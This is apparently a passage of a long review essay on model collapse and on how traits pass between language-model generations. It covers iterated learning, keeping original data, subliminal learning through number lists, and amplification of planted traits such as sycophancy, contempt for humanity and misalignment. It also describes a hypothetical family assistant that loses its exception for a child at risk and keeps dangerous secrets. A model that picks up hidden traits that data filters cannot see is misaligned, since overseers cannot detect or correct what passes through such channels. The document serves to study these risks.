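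Their model accounts for both results. They describe a learner's expectations about the frequency of a name with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1 with a setting they write as $\alpha/2$. When $\alpha/2$ is below 1, the curve is highest at the two ends, so the learner expects one name to dominate. When it is above 1, the curve peaks in the middle. After seeing a name $x$ times in $N$, the learner's average estimate of its frequency is

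$$\frac{x + \alpha/2}{N + \alpha}$$

The value that best fitted the students was 0.026, which means an extreme preference for a single name. With that value, the formula gives a name that appears once in ten an estimate of 0.102, almost exactly the observed frequency, so the bias is practically invisible in one learner. It shows up in the chain because a name that happens to drop to zero gets an estimate of about 0.003 and hardly ever comes back.

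This is close to the drift described in the previous section. Reali and Griffiths point out that if learners use the average estimate directly, the chain is mathematically the same as the Wright-Fisher model with mutation, and they developed the link further in *Words as alleles* (2010). The prior corresponds to mutation because it determines how readily a lost variant reappears. So the sampling view and the regularization view share much of their mathematics, and they differ mainly on the strength and direction of learners' preferences.

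Learners' preferences can favor variety. In a third experiment, students watched ten coin flips rigged to come out nine to one, and then predicted ten more. Each student's predictions became the next student's data. In nine of ten families, the predictions moved back toward an even split, because people expect coins to be fair. In the remaining family, the first student predicted ten tails, and every later student saw only tails.

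Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, got a similar result with chains of people who each learned a mathematical function from the previous person's answers. The chains settled on whatever functions the learners were inclined to expect, and the researchers recommend the method for discovering such inclinations.

Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith (2017), in *The cognitive roots of regularization in language*, noted that the difference between words and coins might come from memory load, because the students had tracked six objects in one task and a single coin in the other. They tested 512 people online with either words for objects or marbles from containers, and with either one item or six. Both language and load increased regularization. People regularized when they produced their answers, not when they took in the frequencies, which is a little like sampling at low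 temperature from a model whose probabilities are accurate. Ferdinand and colleagues also warn against inferring long-run outcomes directly from individual biases, because the effect of memory load became more complicated when they simulated several generations.

Ferdinand and colleagues define regularization as a loss of entropy, the standard measure of how unpredictable a set of outcomes is. This definition is useful for values because variation can become more predictable without any variant disappearing. For example, two forms that speakers use at random may each become tied to a different class of noun. Learners also preserve such patterns more often. In an experiment by Hudson Kam and Newport that Ferdinand and colleagues describe, adults heard a main determiner (a word like "the") with 60% of nouns and other determiners with the rest. They used the main determiner 70% of the time when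 there were two others, and nearly 90% of the time when there were sixteen. People regularized less when the other determiners consistently went with particular nouns.

Crutchfield and Whalen (2010), in *Structural Drift*, offer a reason why fully predictable patterns last. Their learners infer a small machine that could have produced the sequence they observe, then use it to generate a sequence for the next learner. A machine that strictly alternates between 0 and 1 always produces the same pattern, so the next learner recovers it exactly. If a machine has any randomness, its samples vary slightly, and the inferred machines drift from one learner to the next. On this account, a rule without exceptions can last even if the learner's prior doesn't favor it, because sampling from it introduces no error.

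### Irregular verbs and the need to be understood

Most English verbs follow a rule and form the past tense with "-ed", but speakers have to learn exceptions such as "went" and "wrung" one by one. Many of the most common verbs are irregular, which is what a bottleneck would produce. A child hears "went" constantly, so every generation learns it, but the same child may reach adulthood having heard "wrung" only a few times. According to Bunyan and colleagues, the original version of the iterated learning model explained the mixture of regular and irregular forms in language.

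Rare verbs regularize faster than common ones, but that alone doesn't prove that learners prefer rules. Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts (2022) explain that drift could produce the same pattern, because it is stronger among verbs that a learner seldom hears.

Some rare forms also carry meaning that the common form doesn't. Vanmassenhove (2025), in *Losing our Tail, Again*, describes translation systems that rendered the English "president" as the masculine *président* far more often than the feminine *présidente*. When she and her colleagues repeatedly trained such systems on their own output, the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared. Regularizing a verb leaves a sentence's meaning intact, but losing *présidentes* removes a gender distinction. Her position paper argues that human transmission differs because people's biases lead to structure that lets them say more. She cites one estimate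 that English vocabulary has grown by more than 70% in fifty years.

Human languages seem to stay expressive because people use them to talk to each other. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) recounts how laboratory chains such as those of Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) lose unpredictable variation and gain structure that is easier to learn. But the easiest language to learn would have one word for everything. In 2015, Kirby, Tamariz, Cornish and Smith separated the effects of learning and communication. Chains in which people only learned and reproduced a language drifted toward that extreme, with the same words covering many meanings. When people also had to make themselves understood, the chains ended with compositional languages, which are both learnable and expressive.

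*AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission* (2024), a one-page letter to *Nature* from Kenny Smith, Simon Kirby, Shangmin Guo and Thomas Griffiths, applied this idea to language models. It argues that the trade-off between compression and expressiveness explains why models degrade when they train on their own output. On this account, successive models that only imitate one another are under pressure to simplify but not to remain useful to a listener. The letter proposes this explanation without testing it experimentally.

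### Ten generations of Llama and Mistral

Guo and colleagues ran the experiment with two 7-billion-parameter models, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, first finetuning them on 50,000 passages of human text. Each generation produced 50,000 continuations of 50-token prompts, and the next generation was trained on them. Every generation started from the original base model so that all had the same prior. They ran the ten-generation chain five times for each condition.

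Researchers counted fifty types of sentence construction and grouped them by how common they were in the original text. By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter had kept 32% of its original entropy and the most common quarter had kept 88%. Rhetorical questions and sentences like "It was Mary who called" disappeared early. Constructions that depend on context or on the speaker's purpose lasted about four generations on average, while plain grammatical ones lasted almost nine.

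The share of regular forms in a test set of English verbs rose from 62% to 87%, and irregular forms declined by 42.7%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a rise from 62% to 87% would cut the irregular share by about two-thirds. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" lasted until the tenth. German and Turkish showed the same trend, although Turkish had little irregularity to begin with.

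The prediction they considered most important was about how systematically the form of sentences matched their meaning. They expected ordinary model collapse to weaken this match from the start. They expected iterated learning without communication to strengthen it for a while, as the text became more orderly, and then ruin it. Their score for the match rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. A second chain, which began with artificial text that was already perfectly regular, started higher, at 0.52, and ended at almost the same score, 0.33. This would be expected if both chains were converging to a shared prior.

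They then filtered the text before each round of training. One filter kept a random 70% of passages. The other kept the 70% that a larger model rated best on three tests: whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether its statements were consistent with each other, and whether a summary preserved its content.

| After ten generations (Llama 2) | No filter | Random 70% | Best-rated 70% |
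|---|---|---|---|
| Match of form and meaning (0.41 at the start) | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Share of regular verb forms (0.62 at the start) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Variety of constructions, in bits | 3.14 | 3.21 | 4.28 |

Random filtering made practically no difference. The quality filter slowed regularization, but irregular forms still declined by 15.3%. Guo and colleagues treat the quality filter as a stand-in for communication, though they acknowledge that a one-way judge is not a conversation partner. The result held with a judge from a different family of models.

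There are several reasons to be careful with these results. Each condition had only five runs, and the researchers report that their 95% intervals at that sample size cover the true value only 81–83% of the time. The very large effect sizes mostly reflect how similar repeated runs of the same model on the same recipe are. The central prediction rests on a modest rise in a score for form and meaning that the researchers adapted themselves, although accuracy on an existing test of generalization followed the same curve. We also can't conclude much about context from the early loss of context-dependent constructions, because those constructions were among the rarest.

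Guo and colleagues seem to have the direction of one of their five predictions wrong. They report that the Zipf's law exponent for word frequencies dropped from 1.07 to 0.82 and interpret this as a narrowing of the distribution, but a lower exponent means a flatter distribution. At 1.07, the most common word is about 1,600 times as frequent as the thousandth most common, and at 0.82 only about 290 times. The vocabulary did shrink, from 28,412 distinct words to 14,209, which is much better evidence of loss than the exponent.

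The sampling settings, a temperature of 0.8 and a nucleus threshold of 0.95, also make rare items rarer, even if the learner has no preferences. Temperature explains only part of the effect, since the share of regular verbs still reached 81% at a temperature of 1.

The verbs are the most telling result and the strangest. Sampling can lose "wrung", but it can't put "wringed" in its place, and cautious sampling settings should suppress such an unusual form. The spread of "wringed" would suggest that the students were generalizing a rule. But every student started from a base model trained on enormous amounts of human text, in which "wrung" is the normal form. If the prior is what that model usually writes, the chain should have converged on "wrung". Guo and colleagues attribute the change to a separate preference for simplicity in the way networks learn. That may be right, but their tables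 compare each generation with human text and not with the base model's own output, so they can't separate the effect of this preference from that of the base model's habits. Guo and colleagues also say that nobody has established when finetuning approximates the learning in Griffiths and Kalish's proof.

### The exception as an irregular verb

The family assistant's general rule is to keep confidences, and the exceptions to it are like irregular verbs. Some come up every day, such as passing on a message when the person who confided it agrees. Like "went", they appear many times in each generation's data. The exception for a child at risk is rare, like "wrung". With so few examples, a student model with any bias toward the simple rule has little evidence against it, and may treat the examples as mistakes by a teacher that otherwise keeps confidences.

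The same reasoning applies to the assistant's rare remark about the habit of telling small lies. Like the less common name in Reali and Griffiths's experiment, the remark appears under no condition that would predict it. A chain of learners who expect a question to have one answer would drop it, even if each learner, taken alone, seemed to reproduce it accurately. A developer who checked only one round of training would probably see nothing wrong.

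But the child-at-risk exception, unlike an irregular verb, has a reason behind it, which a student can also pick up from other conversations. A learner has to memorize "went" because nothing about the meaning of "go" explains it. A student might learn "keep confidences unless someone is in danger" as a single compact rule, in which case regularization would strengthen the exception and could even turn 90% compliance into 100%. Hudson Kam and Newport's finding that people leave predictable variation alone points in this direction. Whether a student learns a single rule or a rule plus a memorized exception depends on which is simpler for the base model, and no one has measured that for a value like this one.

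Guo and colleagues' filter wouldn't help much here. It rewards passages that inform a reader, and a conversation in which the assistant keeps a dangerous secret can be clear, consistent and easy to summarize. To preserve the exception the way a listener preserves a language, a judge would have to see conversations in which a child is at risk and give the assistant a lower score for saying nothing.

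## The case that original data prevents the loss

The sampling and regularization arguments both assume that each generation learns only from what the previous one produced. Several researchers, many of them at Stanford, reply that this assumption doesn't reflect how developers work, because the old web text is still available when they train the next model. On this view, the best-known collapse results come from discarding data, and the problem largely goes away when developers keep it.

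The evidence for this reply is good for average performance but much weaker for rare behaviors, because nearly every result in this literature concerns an average.

### Keeping all the data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues pretrained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. In every round, the newest model wrote as much text as the original dataset contained. The models got steadily worse at predicting stories held back from training when this text replaced the earlier training data, but did as well as before or slightly better when it was added to that data.

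Accumulation also gives later models more text to learn from. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers discarded the old data but had the latest model write enough text to match the accumulated total. Performance still declined, though more slowly, so the older data does more than add volume. (People didn't write TinyStories; GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. "Original" data in this experiment just means data from outside the lineage.)

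The researchers then proved a version of the result for linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship between inputs and answers. Each round's model gives new, slightly noisy answers to the same inputs. If $E_1$ is the first model's expected error, the error of the $n$-th model is

$$E_n^{\text{replace}} = n\,E_1, \qquad E_n^{\text{accumulate}} = E_1 \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1$$

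Under accumulation, the $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data when it arrives, so its noise shifts the model $1/i$ as much as it would under replacement. Squaring that shift gives the terms in the sum. The tenth model has 10 times the first model's error under replacement but only 1.55 times under accumulation. No later model under accumulation exceeds 1.65 times.

This bound applies to squared error averaged over all inputs. Because the inputs never change, it also doesn't cover situations dropping out of the data.

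Another of their experiments shows how an average can hide a loss. They trained image models on 200,000 photographs of faces. The error rose far more slowly with accumulation than with replacement, and the generated faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. The researchers judged this from sample images and did not count how often each feature appeared, so it is suggestive evidence that accumulation can preserve a dataset's main features while losing minor ones.

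Accumulation doesn't always protect the average either. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs a family of distributions in which a model fitted to $n$ real samples is very accurate but gives a probability of about $1/(2n)$ to a region where real data never falls. If the developer adds $n$ synthetic samples, there is roughly a 39% chance that at least one lands in that region. If one does, the next model is fitted to it as if it were real data and gives the region far more weight. The example is artificial, but it shows that keeping the original data is not enough for every kind of model.

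### Keeping a share of it

Developers who don't want to train on everything they have accumulated can keep a fixed set of real data and add $\lambda$ synthetic examples for each real one, all from the latest model. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proves that successive models then stay close to the best achievable model if the first model is good enough and $\lambda$ is small enough. Even for a model class that can represent the data perfectly, the proof requires $\lambda$ to be below one half, so more than two-thirds of each training set must be real.

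In practice, their image models sometimes remained stable with more synthetic data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one type of model was stable with equal amounts of real and synthetic data. On a set of faces, it was stable only when $\lambda$ was below about one half.

The theorem limits how far the model's parameters move, but it doesn't directly limit the loss of any particular item. It also assumes that each model continues from its predecessor's parameters. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that, to their knowledge, no leading developer has trained a major model that way. They add that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a fall in the share of real data doesn't necessarily lead to collapse.

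Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, tested a compromise between replacement and accumulation. All data stays in a growing pool, but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size, because computing budgets may not grow as fast as the supply of synthetic text. They tried this on five problems, including pretraining on TinyStories and finetuning Google's Gemma 2 models to follow instructions. In every case, the error on real data was higher than under full accumulation and lower than under replacement, and it usually leveled off.

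They also found that a little synthetic data reduced the error when real data was scarce, but any amount increased it when real data was plentiful.

### The family assistant with a growing pool

The fixed-size recipe is a useful test for the family assistant's exception. Suppose, as before, that each model writes both sides of 50,000 conversations. On average, a child is at risk in 2.5 of the conversations in the original batch.

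After nine synthetic rounds, each the same size as the original set, the original conversations are a tenth of the pool. A training sample of 50,000 contains about 5,000 of them, including on average 0.25 original cases of a child at risk instead of 2.5. There is a 78% chance that the sample contains no original case of a child at risk.

The sample can also contain cases that later models wrote. If every model copies frequencies exactly, as in the drift calculation, the combined number is still 2.5 on average. The chance that the tenth model sees no case at all depends on the recipe:

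| Training data for each model | Chance that the tenth model sees no case |
|---|---|
| Latest 50,000 conversations only | 65% |
| Random 50,000 from everything so far | 26% |
| Everything so far | 8% |

The 8% is the chance that the original batch contained no cases. If it contains at least one, that case stays in the pool permanently, so a model trained on a fixed-size sample from it can relearn a behavior that its predecessor missed. Under replacement, the behavior can't return this way.

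So if chance is the only thing that removes the behavior, accumulation offers real protection. But suppose the first model, trained on the original batch, fails to learn the exception because it is biased toward the simpler rule, and in all nine synthetic rounds the assistant keeps quiet when a child is at risk. The pool then contains about 25 conversations in which a child is at risk, and the assistant alerts an adult in only two or three of them. The original examples all remain, but the newer ones outnumber them by about nine to one.

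### Average error and rare items

Most of these experiments score language models by cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to real text. Because the score is an average, it is insensitive to rare failures. Suppose the assistant has lost the exception and now gives those replies a probability 22,000 times lower than before. The score worsens by 10 in each affected conversation, but if one conversation in 20,000 is affected, the average worsens by only 0.0005 per conversation. With 500 tokens per conversation, that is about 0.000001 per token, which no experiment of this kind would detect.

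Average error can stay bounded even if models lose rare behaviors in the way the sampling argument predicts. Much of the disagreement over model collapse comes from using that term for both rising average error and the loss of rare behaviors.

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found that they used the term in eight different ways, often several in one paper. They weighed the evidence by how realistic each study's conditions were and made a forecast for some of the meanings.

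| Meaning of "model collapse" | Their forecast |
|---|---|
| Average error rises catastrophically | Will not happen |
| Average error grows without limit | Will not happen |
| Average error is at all higher than with real data alone | None |
| Variety shrinks toward zero | A total loss would take trillions of models |
| Additional data improves models at a different rate | May happen |
| Distinct groups within the data vanish or blur together | Some losses; number and speed unknown |
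| The tail of the data vanishes | Some losses; number and speed unknown |
| Models produce things with no basis in the real data | None |

These definitions can lead researchers to opposite conclusions from the same graph. In an experiment by Alemohammad and others (2023), an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. Alemohammad's group counted this as collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered it evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

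The estimate of trillions of models comes from the same idealized copying process that the sampling argument uses. In that process, the expected time until only one item remains is proportional to the number of samples multiplied by the entropy of the original data, and public human text contains roughly a quadrillion tokens. The estimate can't be used to predict how long a rare item lasts.

The forecast assumes that developers will pretrain on ever more data and that both real and synthetic text will accumulate on the web. That is reasonable for pretraining, the position paper's subject, but less clearly true of finetuning, where a developer might well train a new assistant only on the latest assistant's answers. How much original data developers keep is a separate question. Schaeffer and colleagues also note that, as far as they know, nobody had connected the definitions that don't involve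 average error to assumptions about which data survives. The proof that accumulation bounds average error therefore has no established counterpart for the tail.

Dohmatob and others (2024), quoted by Schaeffer and colleagues, argue that collapse persists unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks toward zero. They count any critical degradation as collapse, so their claim conflicts less with the bounded-error results than it appears to.

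### New real data in every round

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, study a more favorable setting than the accumulation experiments, because people keep writing. In each round, new real data and new synthetic data join everything collected so far. They call this contaminated recursive training. Where $\alpha$ is the real share of each new batch and $r$ measures how fast the learner would improve on real data alone, they prove that after $t$ rounds the distance between the model and the true distribution is at most about

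$$C\,t^{-\min(r,\,\alpha)}$$

for some constant $C$. (There is an extra logarithmic factor when $r$ and $\alpha$ are equal.) The model therefore eventually reaches the true distribution, which is a stronger result than a bounded error. With a small real share, though, it may take a very long time.

For the rare behavior, we can measure distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The bound rules out complete loss of the behavior only when it guarantees a distance smaller than the behavior's frequency, here 0.00005. If the constant is 1 and half of each new batch is real, the bound falls to that level after about 400 million rounds, even for a fast learner. The actual distance can be far smaller than this upper bound, and new real examples of the behavior would keep arriving. Still, the theorem provides no useful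 assurance about this behavior over ten generations.

Wang and colleagues also describe an experiment by Briesch and others (2023) in which language models were trained in each round on new real data as well as synthetic data. The models' text remained mostly coherent, but its variety declined.

In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) studied diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. They trained each generation on a mixture of fresh real samples and samples from the current model, without keeping data from earlier generations. They found that when errors are small, an error made $m$ generations ago contributes to the current error with weight $(1-\alpha)^{2m}$, where $\alpha$ is the share of fresh data. They illustrated this by training a model for 20 generations on points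 from a ten-dimensional distribution with several clusters.

| Fresh data | Weight of an error one generation old | Five generations old | Result at generation 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 35% | Points scatter progressively |
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% | Some spreading, clusters still visible |
| 90% | 1% | practically 0 | Stable |

With 10% fresh data, the model produced points where there should be none, which is a different failure from losing rare ones. The error measure, the $\chi^2$ divergence, is also much more sensitive to excess than to absence. If a model stops producing an item with probability $p$, the divergence increases by only about $p$, or 0.00005 for a child at risk. If it produces the same item a hundred times as often as it should, the increase is almost ten thousand times as large. This result, too, is about the distribution as a whole.

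### One real data point

The most striking claim for original data is that a single real example per round can be enough. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, proved it for certain models in the exponential family, a class of distributions that a fixed list of averages describes completely. A bell curve, for instance, is fully determined by its mean and variance. In general, such a model gives an outcome $s$ the probability

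$$f(s \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\, e^{\sum_a \theta_a \phi_a(s)}$$

where the $\phi_a$ are the features whose averages matter, the $\theta_a$ are the adjustable parameters, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Their examples include the Poisson distribution, which describes counts, and the Ising model, which physicists use to study magnets. These models are far simpler than neural networks, and the researchers acknowledge that large networks operate in a very different regime.

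If such a model trains only on its own samples, using the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the data most probable, it drifts until its samples no longer vary in the features that it tracks. But if the developer adds $m$ real data points to the $M$ synthetic ones in every round, the parameters can instead settle into a stable long-run distribution:

$$p(\theta) \propto e^{-2m\,D(q,\theta)}$$

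Here $D(q,\theta)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model is from the real distribution $q$. $M$ doesn't appear in the formula because the random drift in each round and the pull of the real points both shrink in proportion to $1/M$, so their balance stays the same. A single real point can therefore counteract a million synthetic ones. In a simulation with ten magnets, 50 synthetic samples and one real point per round, the model had not collapsed after ten million rounds.

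The model avoids collapse but doesn't stay close to the truth. With one real point per round, its parameters vary widely over successive rounds, though they keep returning toward the truth. Parameters at a divergence of 1 from the truth still have about 14% of the density of a perfect match.

The wandering is a serious problem for a rare item. In the simplest version, the model tracks only whether a conversation contains the behavior. The long-run distribution of the behavior's frequency then depends on $2mp$, where $m$ is the number of real conversations per round and $p$ is the behavior's true frequency, so $mp$ is the average number of real examples per round. With $p$ at 1 in 20,000 and one real conversation per round, $2mp$ is 0.0001, and the behavior is absent about 99.9% of the time. The most likely frequency moves away from zero only when $2mp$ exceeds 1, which takes more than 10,000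 real conversations per round. Technically the lineage hasn't collapsed in either case, since the behavior can always return, but with one real conversation per round, a user in a given year would almost certainly find it missing.

A prior can also prevent collapse in some of these models, such as the Ising model, but the prior that Jangjoo and colleagues tested in the Poisson model doesn't. When a prior prevents collapse without any real data, the long-run distribution is proportional to the square of the prior, so a nine-to-one preference becomes 81 to one. This is another version of the regularization argument's result that learners who always pick the likeliest hypothesis exaggerate what they already favor.

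### Which data counts as original

Any good supply of human text is original data for rare words. The developer taught the assistant's exception with particular conversations, though, and fresh web pages contain few or no examples of an assistant deciding whether to break a confidence. Including a large share of human text in each round could therefore restore rare vocabulary without helping to restore the exception.

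Wang and colleagues show that if the real data comes from a biased source that never improves, recursive training still converges, but to the biased source. A lineage of models whose only real data is web text would therefore be pulled toward the way people on the web handle such situations, regardless of what the first assistant did.

A developer who knows about the exception can deal with this easily. Adding 50 conversations that demonstrate it to every training set of 50,000 would supply about twenty times as many examples as occur naturally. The added examples could be synthetic if someone checks them, since *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* finds that an outside verifier, human or model, can keep retraining from collapsing. But this works only for behaviors that someone has identified. For the others, the surest of these methods is to include all the original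 conversations in every round, since a fixed-size sample of a growing pool contains fewer of the originals each time.

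## The case that traits survive repeated distillation

The arguments so far assume that a student learns a behavior from examples of it, and so loses the behavior when the examples run out or the student discounts them. On the persistence view, a model's values are broader dispositions that shape everything it writes, including outputs that don't display them. A student trained on those outputs could pick up a disposition without seeing any examples of it.

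For the family assistant, thousands of conversations about things like a child's fever or a late walk home could then help pass on the concern behind the child-at-risk exception. The evidence for this kind of transmission is stronger than one might expect, but it comes from traits much cruder than a rare exception and from training conditions that many developers don't use.

### Owls in lists of numbers

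Cloud and colleagues called their hidden channel subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they used a system prompt (a standing instruction supplied before each conversation) to tell a teacher model that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter removed the 23% to 38% of replies that weren't correctly formatted lists. The researchers finetuned a student, a copy of the same model without the owl prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student came to prefer owls too. Other versions used computer code or written-out reasoning instead of numbers, and a tendency toward harmful behavior instead of a favorite animal.

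Independent researchers have reproduced the result, though the effect varies widely between traits and models. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) followed the same steps and added a control student trained on numbers from a model with no special prompt. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump as its favorite politician in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student trained on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. Yet a simple classifier could barely tell a teacher's number lists from the control lists, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

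Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did. Chess moves transmitted traits more weakly than numbers, and a model from the French company Mistral showed almost no effect with either. Lists of one-digit numbers transmitted the preference more strongly than lists of three-digit numbers, although Van der Weijden and colleagues had expected the shorter numbers to leave less room for a hidden signal.

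Distillation that transmits one trait can weaken another that the developer wanted to keep, which matters for values in particular. The untreated Qwen model declined to name a favorite politician about 20–25% of the time. Students trained on numbers generated by a politician-loving teacher declined less often, although their training data contained nothing about politics or declining to answer.

### Why an imitation step can't lead away from the teacher

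Cloud and colleagues also proved a result for a teacher and student that start from the same parameters. If the student is trained to imitate the teacher on any data, a small enough training step can't increase the student's loss on the teacher's own training objective.

The reason is easiest to see when the student minimizes the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting parameters and $\delta$ the small change that learning the trait made in the teacher. For an input $x$, let $J(x)$ be the table of how strongly each output responds to each parameter. The teacher's output on $x$ has then shifted by about $J(x)\,\delta$. The student is still at $\theta_0$, and its first step toward closing that gap is

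$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J(x)^{\top} J(x)\,\delta$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. To see whether this step points the same way as the teacher's change, multiply the two:

$$\delta \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J(x)\,\delta \rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

If the teacher's change came from a small step down its own loss, the student's step can't raise that loss either, because a square can't be negative.

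In this derivation, $x$ can be unrelated to owls, as long as learning to love owls changed the teacher's response to $x$, however slightly. If the response didn't change, the student learns nothing from it.

The square appears because the same table $J(x)$ is used twice, once for the teacher's shift and once for the student's correction. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives the effect from a single training example and traces it to the table being the same both times. If the student starts from different parameters, it has a different table, and the product can be positive or negative. This would explain why the channel mostly requires a shared base model.

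The theorem covers a single small step, but real training takes many. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats the theorem as a local result that applies near the starting point. The first update points partly toward the teacher, but later ones need not. Making the teacher's change larger at first gives the student a clearer signal, but it can also reduce the fraction of that change the student recovers. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) studies many-step training in a small network on images of handwritten digits, and attributes the transfer to gradient alignment that lasted through training.

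For rare values, the theorem is also limited because it applies only to the teacher's overall loss. Suppose the assistant learned all its habits together from 50,000 conversations, two or three of which show the child-at-risk exception. An imitation step can't make the student worse on the whole set, but it can make the student worse on those two or three if it improves the student on the others. The theorem would cover the exception itself only if the teacher's last small change came from the exception alone.

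### Traits that act as a single push

The theorem doesn't explain why some traits transfer between language models and others don't. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism. A network processes text by computing long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behavior, such as making it talk more about cats. Blank and colleagues found that a prompt like "You love cats" changes a model in much the same way as adding one such vector. A student trained on the number lists the teacher generates then learns a similar vector. When they reset the student's activations along that vector's direction to the base model's values, more than half of the trait-related behavior disappeared.

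A constant push toward cats in a model's internal representations affects everything it writes, including numbers. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the other effects, which are specific to that model. A student with the same internal layout can lower its error by learning the same push. A different model represents cats along a different direction, so the remaining effects don't help it learn the push.

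Blank and colleagues tested this account by building a vector for each of 16 animals and checking whether adding it made the base model name that animal. It never did for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and preferences for those four animals did not pass to students. More generally, prompts didn't transfer when a single vector captured their effect poorly.

The mechanism supports the survival of broad dispositions, but it may not cover the child-at-risk exception. A love of owls pushes the same way in every conversation, whereas the exception requires the assistant to keep nearly all confidences and disclose a few. A constant push toward either secrecy or disclosure would violate part of that instruction. General concern for children could plausibly work as a single push, but the instruction about when to break a confidence probably couldn't. Blank and colleagues tested no conditional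 trait of this kind, so this is an inference from their result on prompts that a vector captures poorly.

They also found that transmission depends on how the student trains. Many researchers finetune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each of the model's weight matrices $W$ fixed and learns a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. The rank $r$ is often between 8 and 64, while $W$ may have thousands of rows and columns, so the correction can change the model in only a few directions at once. In all three models that Blank and colleagues compared, full finetuning, which adjusts every weight, passed on no preference beyond what the base model already had. They see low-rank training as part of the mechanism. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nief and others conclude the whole effect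 is an artifact of LoRA. Either way, a developer who finetunes every weight has little reason to rely on this effect.

### Seven traits and three ways of training

Subliminal learning is usually a single step from one teacher to one student. Roe and colleagues studied repeated rounds, with the trait visible in the training text. They finetuned a model on a small set of examples to give it one of seven traits, then trained each new model on text from the one before. The traits were "bliss" (a mystical, effusive tone), superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, contempt for humanity, pessimism about the chip company NVIDIA, and misalignment, which they instilled with examples of reckless financial advice.

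Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each generation's answers to 12 questions per trait from 1 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait and for coherence. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than in the model where they first planted it.

In the simplest method, each model answered open-ended questions about work, health and personal dilemmas, and a fresh copy of the initial model was trained on the answers. Traits mostly faded or held steady, which is why Roe and colleagues call the process idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes nothing further. The few cases of growth were sensitive to small changes in the setup. With 24 planted examples and 30 or 40 new answers per round, superstitious optimism grew until the model's replies were mostly lucky emojis, but with 26 planted examples it fell almost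 to zero by the sixth round.

They tried to reproduce the growth by rerunning such settings with new random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Growth appeared in 43 of 170 reruns that kept the same planted model, but in only 1 of 170 that planted the trait again. Much of the difference arises because planting is unreliable at this scale. For hopelessness, 14 examples brought the model's score just past 5, 16 brought it past 40, and 18 brought it past 80.

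In the second method, models wrote whole documents from a neutral opening, to imitate how web text enters pretraining. Roe and colleagues tested three traits and four models this way, and the trait grew in 12 of 270 runs. In the examples they highlight, a trait grew with 30 documents per round and held steady or faded with 50.

The third method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, raising the chance of the preferred response $y^+$ relative to the rejected one $y^-$. For each pair it minimizes

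$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model being trained gives a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the round's starting model, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training resists moving away from the round's starting model. The preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, as if users always liked the newest version best.

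Traits grew reliably only when each round continued from the previous round's weights. The reference model in the formula then changes each round, and each update pushes the model further from the initial model's answers. Bliss grew a great deal, contempt for humanity moderately, and misalignment hardly at all. When training restarted each round, one setting still produced a small rise, but it stopped after the second round.

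| Training method | Start of each round | What happened to the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on answers | Initial model | Held or faded; rare, fragile growth |
| Finetuning on documents | Initial model | Held or faded; growth in 12 of 270 runs |
| Preference training | Previous model | Grew in most settings |
| Preference training | Initial model | Held or faded, with one small rise |

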